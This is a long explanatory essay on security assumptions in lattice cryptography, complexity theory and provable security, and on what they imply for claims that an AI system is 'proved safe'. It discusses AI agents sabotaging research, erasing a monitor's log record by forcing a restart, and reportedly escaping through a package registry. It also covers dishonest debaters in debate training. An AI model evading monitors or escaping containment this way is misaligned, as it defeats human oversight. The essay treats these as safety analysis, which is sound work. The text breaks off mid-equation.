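Ring-LWE treats each list of n numbers as a polynomial, usually modulo xⁿ + 1. Multiplying by x shifts every number one place, and the last moves to the front with its sign flipped. One list therefore stands for n equations, which makes keys much smaller. Lattices with the same shifting property are called ideal lattices.

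In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev published a proof that ring-LWE is hard if certain problems are hard on the worst ideal lattices. They described this as a very strong guarantee. The 2017 NIST submission for NewHope, an encryption scheme, cited the guarantee as part of its security argument.

Bernstein recounts on his cr.yp.to blog how confidence in ideal lattices then fell. Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data, with the usual choice of polynomials, turned out to be breakable by a polynomial-time quantum attack. Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published the details in 2025. Their estimate of the attack's speed relies on a conjecture in number theory that is supported by overwhelming evidence. Researchers still disagree about some other ideal lattices. Bernstein thinks that no expert would now recommend ideal lattices as a foundation for security.

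The attack breaks Gentry's system because that system relied directly on these lattices, but it doesn't break ring-LWE. The 2012 theorem implies only that ring-LWE is hard if the ideal-lattice problems are hard, so ring-LWE could still be hard even if they are easy. People who trusted NewHope because of the theorem need another reason to trust it, such as a long record of failed attacks on ring-LWE itself.

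Because the dependency was explicit, designers also had time to react. Kyber, NewHope's successor, uses module lattices, which combine several polynomials. The number of polynomials is the rank, and ideal lattices have rank 1. Kyber's designers cited the advances in attacks on rank 1 and noted that higher ranks have less structure to exploit. NIST later standardized Kyber as ML-KEM. In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether the attacks would stay limited to rank 1.

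### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

Five months later, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that crosses this line for very large lattices. Its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

ignoring polynomial factors, where n is the degree of the polynomials, k is the rank, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n). Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected an attack to need.

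The formula alone could badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether ML-KEM is safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that an attack on even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. But ML-KEM has n = 256, so if poly(k) were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the formula would give 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, an alarmingly small number. A factor of 16 in the exponent is enough to turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴. Reducing that factor would therefore make an attack much faster, and the group expects the algorithm to improve soon.

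The new algorithm's advantage appears as n increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the related signature standard, are also protected because they reach higher security levels by increasing k and keeping n at 256.

The day after the announcement, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, could list the standards that needed review. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the module version of learning with errors, and FN-DSA relies on a related problem called NTRU. Browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. Ryan advised ML-KEM users to do nothing yet, because changing keys or algorithms in a hurry was riskier than leaving them alone.

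Because the assumption was named, people knew which systems to check, but they needed a separate cost estimate to decide whether to replace any of them.

Anthropic's research strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic structure that the algorithm exploits. An attack on unstructured lattices usually works on structured ones too, because the attacker can ignore the structure. Designers who choose unstructured lattices therefore rely on a weaker assumption, but their systems have larger keys and run more slowly.

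### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other recent attacks on structured lattices run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They use an algorithm that refuted one of the best-known assumptions in complexity theory, the study of how much computation is needed to solve different problems.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three variables, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH.

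Researchers used ETH much as cryptographers use the hardness of factoring. They showed that a fast algorithm for some other problem, such as coloring a graph with three colors, would also solve 3-SAT quickly. If ETH was true, no such algorithm could exist. There are hundreds if not thousands of these conditional lower bounds.

ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on October 26, 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and an Anthropic model refuted it independently that month. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments in

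2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so it eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a tiny example that has three variables and two conditions, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because the conditions share x₂, the algorithm can't count the solutions to each condition separately and multiply. It therefore replaces x₂ in the second condition with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, treating true as 1 and false as 0. The total becomes 5 − 2T, which equals the true count when T = 0.

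At T = 1, the second condition involves only x₃, so the problem splits into two parts. The first has three solutions and the second has one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also calculates the slope of the line, −2, and works back to the answer, 5, at T = 0. For larger problems, it uses several values of T and a more complicated curve. Calculating the slopes takes a lot of computation, and much of the proof is about limiting it.

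None of this helps anyone solve 3-SAT problems in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's best bound tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions an assignment must satisfy), while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

### Replacing the assumption

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of the lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form, although a *WIRED* headline declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". The paper uses the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. It proved that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0.

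An algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would disprove SH. The new algorithms aren't that fast, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

The old reductions still work. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s, counting both variables and clauses, into a graph problem of size L = s². An algorithm that solved the graph problem in 2^(L^(1/2−ε)) steps would solve the formula in about

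2^((s²)^(1/2−ε)) = 2^(s^(1−2ε))

steps, which would contradict SH. Researchers can therefore keep the reduction and replace only the assumption. In the table below, o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n, and the running times leave out polynomial factors.

| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph of n vertices with three colors | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
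| Finding a route through all n vertices of a planar graph | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^o(k log k) | 2^O(k^(1−ε)) |

The loss is largest for k × k Clique, in the last row. In this problem, the vertices of a graph form k rows of k, and the task is to choose one from each row so that every two chosen vertices are connected. Trying every choice takes about 2^(k log k) steps. ETH ruled out an algorithm that takes 2^O(k) steps, but SH doesn't, because it is too coarse to distinguish an exponent of k from one of k log k.

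Szeider has proposed assuming that the old bound for k × k Clique is true. Goldwasser and Kalai warned about this kind of assumption, since for k × k Clique it is identical to the conclusion. The assumption is more useful for other problems, because several lost bounds follow from it.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes instead that no algorithm can find k mutually connected vertices among n in F(k)·nᶜ steps, where F is a computable function and c is a constant that doesn't grow with k. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption can be true even though ETH is false. Molter recovers many of the old bounds from it, but they exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large an input must be before a given speedup appears. A closely related assumption, FPT ≠ M[1], is equivalent to a version of ETH, so it turned out to be false too.

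A lower bound isn't necessarily false when the assumption behind it is, so researchers have had to check problems individually. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) does this for its own results. Some well-known problems, such as finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge, now have subexponential algorithms, so the old bounds ruling them out are false. Most of the paper's own problems require the chosen vertices to be connected to one another. The natural way to write that requirement as a 3-SAT formula uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is roughly n√(log n) · log log n, which is larger than n, so the new algorithm gives no speedup.

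*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes, more radically, that researchers should look for lower bounds that need no hypothesis. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to prove such bounds for general computers, so it proves some for a restricted type of circuit. Brunner and colleagues have listed still weaker assumptions to use if SH also fails.

### How quickly AI models find attacks

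HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude broke its claimed security in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who guided Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. According to Qtonic Quantum, another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

A model can fail to find an attack that exists. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve the known attacks on the AES cipher, Claude at first gave up, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it several times to look for new ideas, it made the best attack on a seven-round version of the cipher 200 to 800 times faster, although the full ten-round cipher remains secure. In the work on HAWK, one copy of Claude dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

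People may now take longer to check an attack than a model takes to find it. Claude developed the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. For ETH, OpenAI used the Lean proof checker to verify a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result.

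A company that relies on its reviewers to catch sabotage by a research agent could repeat the planted-error test before each deployment, with a capable model choosing the errors. It could also record which deployments depend on the reviewers, so that it knows which to restrict if they miss the planted errors.

The company would have less time to react than users of ML-KEM. The new lattice algorithm gains its advantage at sizes far larger than those in use, but an assumption about reviewers concerns the people checking the agent's work today. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors instead of the assumed 95%, four times as many get through. To keep the expected number of missed errors the same, the company would immediately have to cut the number of tasks where such errors can occur by three quarters.

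## The dispute over whether security proofs mislead

HAWK's designers withdrew it after one of its assumptions turned out to be false. A system can also fail when all its assumptions are true, because the proof contains a mistake or describes a different system from the one people use. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have collected such cases for years. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics was "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often led to papers that were "confusing and misleading". In the journal version (2007), they softened the first phrase to "often of limited relevance". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong".

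### What people hear in the word "proof"

Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call a security proof an "argument", because educated readers expect to be able to question an argument. Most people treat a proved theorem as certain and expect its proof to be too technical for outsiders to question. Koblitz and Menezes think both habits do harm in security, where theorems depend on assumptions and a simplified picture of the attacker. They also worry that people will stop looking for weaknesses in a system already "proven secure".

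Experts have also overstated what these proofs establish. Victor Shoup wrote that the only way to attack a system with such a proof is "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period." Koblitz and Menezes reply that he has turned out to be wrong "again and again".

Even an expert can misread his own theorem. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a new proof for a close relative of HMAC, a widely used message authentication code. He concluded that it would withstand about 2⁴⁴ queries on long messages when used with a hash function common at the time. But his reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but nobody knows how to find. The theorem therefore assumes that the hash function resists even attackers who are given such information, and Bellare had considered only attackers who are not. Koblitz and Menezes recalculated and found that the theorem guaranteed security for at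 most 2²² queries, or about four million. Bellare answered that he had "no idea" anyone unfamiliar with this convention would read his paper.

### Proofs that were wrong

Bellare and Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994, and it became the industry standard for RSA encryption. It scrambles a message before applying a function f, such as RSA, that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. To encrypt a message m, Alice picks a random string r and uses two hash functions, G and H:

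- s = (m followed by a row of zeros) ⊕ G(r)
- t = r ⊕ H(s)
- c = f(s, t)

Bob reverses f, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), and uses G(r) to unmask the message. He rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

Bellare and Rogaway argued that nobody can make a ciphertext that passes the zeros test without computing the hashes, and so without already knowing the message. A chosen-ciphertext attacker would then learn nothing by asking for decryptions. But the attacker also holds a valid ciphertext that somebody else made, and the argument didn't rule out altering it into another that passes the test. Shoup pointed out this gap in *OAEP Reconsidered* in 2001.

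He also showed why nobody could fill it in general. Suppose f leaves s readable and hides only t, and suppose anyone can turn the hidden form of t into the hidden form of t ⊕ a, for any string a they choose. Such a function can still be hard to reverse. The attacker does this:

1. Pick a string d, and replace s with s′ = s ⊕ (d followed by zeros).
2. Replace the hidden t with the hidden form of t′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′).
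3. Ask for the decryption. The referee computes t′ ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) = r, finds the zeros in place, and returns m ⊕ d.
4. XOR the answer with d to get m.

If a function with both properties exists, the general theorem is false. Shoup could not prove that one exists, but he did prove that no standard black-box reduction could establish the theorem.

The deployed system avoided this problem because it used RSA, which doesn't leave s readable. *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) proved that OAEP is secure if nobody can recover even s from f(s, t). For RSA, recovering s is as hard as inverting the whole function, so the usual RSA assumption is enough, although the reduction is loose. The standard had therefore been secure in the random oracle model all along, although people had trusted it for seven years because of an invalid proof. Shoup describes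 it as secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. Despite this proof, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can forge another.

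OCB2 divides a message into blocks. For most blocks it XORs a secret mask into both the input and the output of a cipher, but for the last block it masks only the input. The security proof for the masked cipher holds only if the same mask is never used in both ways. An attacker can break this rule by submitting a shortened ciphertext, so that a block from the middle becomes the last one. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) extended the attack to forge any message and recover whole plaintexts. OCB2's security theorem was false, and ISO began removing the scheme from its standard. The attacks don't work on OCB1 or OCB3.

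Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of other flawed proofs and blame the way cryptographers publish. Authors write papers to meet conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices, which reviewers don't have to read. Researchers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's main preprint server in 2002, and 24 a week by 2018. Koblitz and Menezes ask their colleagues not to "have it both ways" by insisting that proofs are essential and then treating errors in them as minor.

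### Correct proofs about other systems

Two Bluetooth devices can agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. To check that nobody has interfered, each device hashes the two x-coordinates with some random numbers and displays six digits for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this method.

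In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke Bluetooth pairing. Their attacker intercepts the points the two devices exchange and changes each y-coordinate to zero. The digits the devices display still match, because they don't depend on the y-coordinates. The altered points lie on different curves, where multiplying them by an even number gives zero. If both devices have picked even secret numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they agree on a key of zero.

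Koblitz and Menezes traced the problem to a small simplification by Lindell, who had treated each point as a single abstract object and hashed all of it. In his version, the altered points would almost certainly have produced different digits on the two screens. The attack therefore didn't refute his theorem, which was about a safer protocol than the one used in headphones.

WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, had two correct security proofs. A device and a router agree on a key through a four-message handshake. They then XOR each packet with a pseudorandom string computed from the key and a packet number. The number starts at zero and rises by one with each packet, so no string should repeat. He et al. (2005) proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker replays or tampers with messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure if packet numbers never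 repeat under the same key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced KRACK, an attack that makes them repeat:

1. The device receives the third handshake message and installs the key.
2. The attacker blocks the device's acknowledgement, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets the packet number to zero.
4. New packets reuse old strings, and the attacker can XOR pairs of ciphertexts, as an eavesdropper could when Alice used her key twice.

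On Android 6 the second installation replaced the key with zeros. Radio interference could trigger a reinstallation even with no attacker present.

Both theorems are still true. The key stayed secret, as He and colleagues had proved, but their model did not include the moment when a device installs the key. The proofs about encryption assumed that something else would keep packet numbers from repeating. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that people had studied the two parts separately and that apparently nobody had looked closely at how they connected. Green also blames the standard, which did not formally describe the handshake's states and left programmers to work from scattered pseudocode.

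### What the model leaves out

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the encryption method used in TLS, which protects web traffic, was secure, and he assured readers that existing implementations were "safe". His model omitted padding, the extra bytes that fill up the last block of a message. Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues sent altered ciphertexts to a server and measured how long it took to reject them. From the delay, they could tell whether the padding was valid, and they used this to work out parts of the original message.

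ML-KEM software has also been vulnerable to timing attacks. Many programs that implemented ML-KEM or its predecessor Kyber, including Kyber's official reference code, divided a secret number by a public one. According to the KyberSlash project, which tracks the problem, the time a division takes on some processors depends on the numbers, so an attacker who measures it can learn about the secret. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, recovered secret keys on two common small processors, in minutes with one version of the attack and in a few hours with the other.

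None of this contradicts a theorem about Kyber. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary receives decryptions but doesn't learn how long each one took, so the theorem doesn't rule out timing attacks. Bernstein complains on the cr.yp.to blog that a defence of ML-KEM that mentions only "cryptanalysis" leaves out timing attacks, because cryptographers usually reserve that word for attacks on the specification. By his count, the reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks.

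Some researchers have tried to bring such leaks into the model, for example by proving that a system stays secure if an attacker learns at most half the bits of its key. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that this helps, because nobody can promise that every physical leak will stay below the limit. Fixes can also interfere with one another. Engineers sometimes add dummy steps so that a computation takes the same time whatever the key is. But an attacker who can make the chip malfunction can find the dummy steps, because a fault in one doesn't change the answer.

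### The case for rigorous proofs

Goldreich argues that rigor matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline. Most scientists study normal behavior or departures from it that they can envision. A cryptographer has to protect a system from an attacker who acts after the design is finished and deliberately creates conditions the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. In his view, cryptographers can reasonably assume that an attacker's computing power is limited, but not that the attacker will follow any particular strategy.

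Goldreich also thinks his critics overlook the importance of which definition of security a proof uses. Suppose designers define encryption as secure if an attacker can't find the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies this definition. Requiring that the attacker can't recover the whole message isn't enough either, because a scheme could encrypt only the second half. He says people proved schemes secure under definitions like these, and when attackers broke the schemes, some observers blamed the proofs instead of the definitions. The proofs about WPA2 fit this account well, since "the key stays secret" was a reasonable goal that fell short of what users needed.

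Security proofs can also show that something that seems impossible can be done. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined such proofs, they did not know whether any existed for hard problems. They later built them from one-way functions, and Goldreich knows of no other reason to believe that they exist.

Goldreich's sharpest criticism is that Koblitz and Menezes accept a proof about one scheme and then trust a slightly different scheme because the change looks harmless. The only way to know is to check whether the proof depends on what was changed. Koblitz and Menezes present Bluetooth as a warning about proofs, but it supports Goldreich's point at least as well. The real protocol differed from the one in Lindell's proof only by leaving two coordinates out of a hash, and the proof needed those coordinates.

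On errors, Goldreich replies that a flawed analysis is a reason to be more careful, and that schemes built on intuition have failed "way more often". He gives no figures, but OCB2 supports part of his case, because its written proofs gave researchers something specific to check, which a designer's unexplained confidence would not have done. Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proofs for study when they noticed what looked like a small flaw. They trusted the design and at first tried to repair the proof. Less than three weeks after they published their attack, other researchers had extended it to recover full messages.

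Proofs also direct attackers and testers towards the assumptions and the model, as happened with TLS. Its designers removed most of the timing difference that had revealed the padding, and thought the remainder was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure provided that the server didn't reveal why it had rejected a message, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan attacked TLS using the remaining timing difference, which violated that condition.

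Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this, agreeing that proofs make designers precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Difficulty in finishing a proof can also reveal a weakness. One reader of Green's post argued that a joint proof of WPA2's two parts would have been easy, and that if the standards body had asked for one, whoever wrote it would have found the flaw.

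Both sides dislike the term "provable security". Goldreich thinks the word "provable" adds nothing to a valid claim of security and implies that such a claim can be made without a proof. He also worries about misplaced trust in formal results. He compares the random oracle to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to heal people and later generations worshipped until King Hezekiah had it destroyed. He would abolish the random oracle model because so many people mistake a proof that uses it for evidence about real systems. Although he defends proofs, he is a stricter critic of this model than Koblitz and Menezes are.

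### What a proof checker can catch

Dziembowski and colleagues describe proofs written by hand as "notoriously error-prone". In HOPSCOTCH, their tool for the Lean proof checker, a proof is a chain of games. For example, the first game might encrypt the message m₀ and the last m₁, and the user has to show that no efficient adversary can tell them apart. The user could do it in three steps:

1. Replace the encryption of m₀ with a random string of the same length, using the assumption that ciphertexts look random.
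2. Observe that a random string is equally likely whether the message was m₀ or m₁.
3. Replace the random string with the encryption of m₁, using the assumption again.

For every step, the user must either prove that two games behave identically or give an explicit reduction to a stated assumption. A general theorem, also checked in Lean, then converts any adversary that distinguishes the first game from the last into distinguishers against the assumptions. Lean would have rejected Bellare and Rogaway's unproved step from "the attacker already knows the message" to chosen-ciphertext security, and Rogaway's use of OCB2's building block outside its stated conditions.

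AI is making such proofs easier to produce. Dziembowski and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to prove small lemmas. They also gave another system, Aristotle, the statement of a theorem about games that behave identically, and it produced a proof with its own intermediate definitions. But a checker compares a proof with a formal statement, and many of the failures lay outside the statement:

| System | What went wrong | Would a proof checker have found it? |
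|---|---|---|
| OAEP | A step of the proof didn't follow | Yes |
| OCB2 | The proof used a building block outside its conditions | Yes |
| Bluetooth | The proof described a slightly different protocol | No |
| WPA2 | Nobody proved the two parts secure together | Only if somebody had tried to prove it |
| Kyber software | The model had no clock | No |

TLS 1.3, the current version, was checked unusually thoroughly. Researchers analyzed one of its handshakes both by hand and with automated tools, but in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack that could make a client misidentify the party it was connected to. They warned that automatic tools can give incorrect or incomplete proofs if the model omits an assumption.

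Green wants machine-checked proofs that cover the actual source code, which would help with errors like the one on Android. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who later worked on KyberSlash, and his colleagues did this for an earlier version of TLS, writing an implementation of about 5,000 lines and verifying it by machine. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof didn't cover timing attacks.

### Calling an AI system "proved safe"

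Errors in proofs are probably the least serious of these problems for AI safety, because proof checkers catch most of them and AI systems are making it easier to write proofs that a machine can check. The mismatch between a model and the real system is more serious.

A cryptographer can write down the whole Kyber algorithm in a few pages. A company also has an exact description of its research agent M in the trained network's weights. But researchers have no agreed, simpler model of a trained network from which they could prove how M will behave. A theorem about M's behavior would probably have to describe a stand-in, such as an ideal predictor or a reward-maximizing agent. The company would then need evidence that M resembles the stand-in closely enough, since a much smaller difference between a model and a real system caused Bluetooth to fail.

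For reasons like this, some AI safety researchers think theory can do less for deep learning than it has done for cryptography. They add that even security engineers don't usually look for airtight guarantees. Engineers improve security step by step, and encryption is only part of their work, because somebody can still steal a private key no matter what has been proved about RSA. Others reply that cryptographers made many of their most valuable inventions by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions.

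The disagreement is partly about which component the theorem describes. Cryptographers can choose an algorithm because they know how to prove something about it, as Bellare and Rogaway did with PSS. Nobody chooses the internal workings of a trained network this way. But engineers write the rules for which commands M may run and when a person must approve them, and they can design these rules so that their properties can be proved.

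Even then, they would have to prove that the parts work together. Suppose a company proves that its monitor will flag every forbidden command if the activity log is complete. It also proves that the log is complete unless the server restarts. If M can cause a restart, it can erase the record of a forbidden command. Both theorems would still be true, just as both proofs about WPA2 remained valid after KRACK.

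Omissions from the model are also more dangerous when the system itself can search for them. Kyber's software leaked secrets while it had the flaw, but a person had to notice the leak and write an attack. The OpenAI agents that escaped through the package registry in July 2026 found that route themselves, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. A safety theorem whose model omitted the same route would not have covered their escape.

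The word "proof" could mislead more people in AI safety than in cryptography. The main readers of a theorem about encryption are engineers, many of whom know that it is conditional. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system, or a member of the public deciding whether to trust it, is less likely to know which assumptions and model the claim "proved safe" depends on. The company selling the system has little commercial reason to explain them.

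A "proved safe" label could also lead people to remove safeguards. Koblitz and Menezes describe how Krawczyk, in designing a faster version of a key-agreement protocol, left out a check on the other party's public key because his proof didn't seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and that attack worked on some versions of the new protocol. A company whose agent had been labeled "proved safe" would have a similar reason to cut back on human review, even if review was its main protection against whatever the theorem left out.

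Koblitz and Menezes would drop the phrase "proof of security" and tell users exactly what the theorem establishes. A regulator could similarly require that the conditions appear in the same sentence as the guarantee. For example, a guarantee might read, "If the agent makes serious errors in at most 2% of tasks, and reviewers catch at least 95% of those errors, then at most 0.1% of its results contain a serious error that reviewers missed." The regulator can then ask for the evidence behind the 2% and the 95%, and ask whether the reviewers were looking for deliberate errors or only accidental ones.

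The regulator would also need somebody independent to keep checking the proof and to compare its model with the system in use. OCB2 was an international standard for nine years before anyone published the flaw in its proof.

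## Debate: deriving honesty from stated assumptions

Nobody has a model of a trained network that is simple enough to prove how the network will behave, but developers do choose the game in which they train it. If they could prove that the only way to do well at the game is to answer questions correctly, then a system that had learned to do well would answer correctly, regardless of its internal workings. Researchers have taken this idea furthest with a game called debate.

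### Debate as a training game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI, Alice, answers a question, and another AI, Bob, argues that the answer is wrong. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the AI that won. Alice and Bob are often copies of the same model.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to defend it. Bob challenges a single step, which calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

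Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes very hard problems, as well as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

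### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* (2020) that when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It had come up in practice when people tried debating under similar rules.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate whether x is prime, where x is the product of two large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it isn't, without finding the factors. Alice says that x is prime anyway. She splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can't find out which without making progress on factoring x. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten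 more. After six rounds, the chance that his range contains the factor is one in a million.

The judge can't treat Bob's failure as evidence against Alice, because Bob would fail in the same way if x really were prime. Alice can therefore lie without being caught because factoring is hard, which is also what keeps RSA secure.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more, and the judge may have to check only one step. But if each claim splits into q subclaims and the argument is d levels deep, it has qᵈ steps at the bottom, usually far too many to write out.

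### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 the same three researchers published a game in which Bob never has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The game goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A referee draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
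2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed beforehand, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are", turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The referee draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
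5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the referee's draw.

The stakes rise by a constant factor each round, so the human's verdict counts most.

In the primality example, Bob says that x is certainly not prime. When Alice lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one of her claims is false. If the ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, he gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice picks a range and bets that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and the tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To make a profit, she would need to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

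Bob's probabilities therefore don't have to be accurate. They only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, just as a pseudorandom generator's output only has to fool efficient distinguishers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob always exists:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a bet that Alice could work out and that would win her at least δ on average. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities to make it less profitable.
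3. Repeat until no such bet is left.

A standard theorem about gradient descent implies that this process ends after about 2^q/δ² shifts. The finished Bob is a program that applies all the shifts in turn, consulting Alice as it runs.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, because choosing each shift requires knowing the true answers. Bellare's theorem about HMAC had a similar gap. Training might find a good enough Bob in some other way, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

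### The theorem and its losses

The theorem depends on how sensitive Alice's arguments are to small mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer flips with probability at most e, the overall answer flips with probability at most ρe, even if somebody coordinates the flips. Suppose a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and six do. Changing the result requires overturning two of those six, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. If only five studies support it, overturning any one of them changes the result, so ρ is 5. When every subclaim must be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

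The same question can have both stable and unstable arguments. To argue that x is prime, Alice could claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor, which has ρ = 10. She could instead claim that x passed most of nine randomly chosen Miller–Rabin tests, since a prime passes every such test and an odd composite number fails at least three quarters of them. Changing that result would require overturning five of the nine tests, so ρ is only 9/5.

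Let R = 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. The theorem has two parts:

- **An honest Alice does well.** If she can answer all her own subclaims and her arguments are ρ-stable, she earns at least R on average, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice does worse.** For every strategy of Alice's that answers a fraction w of questions wrongly, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most (1 − w)R + η. His size is at most about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits.

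Now suppose that training has brought the two close to equilibrium. Bob could not gain more than α by responding differently to Alice's strategy, and Alice could not gain more than α by changing it, given how Bob would respond. Choose a small ε, set η = εR, and let α be less than εR. Suppose also that each of the honest Alice's two conditions fails on at most a fraction εR of questions. Then

(1 − 2ε)R − α ≤ Alice's payoff ≤ (1 − w)R + η + α,

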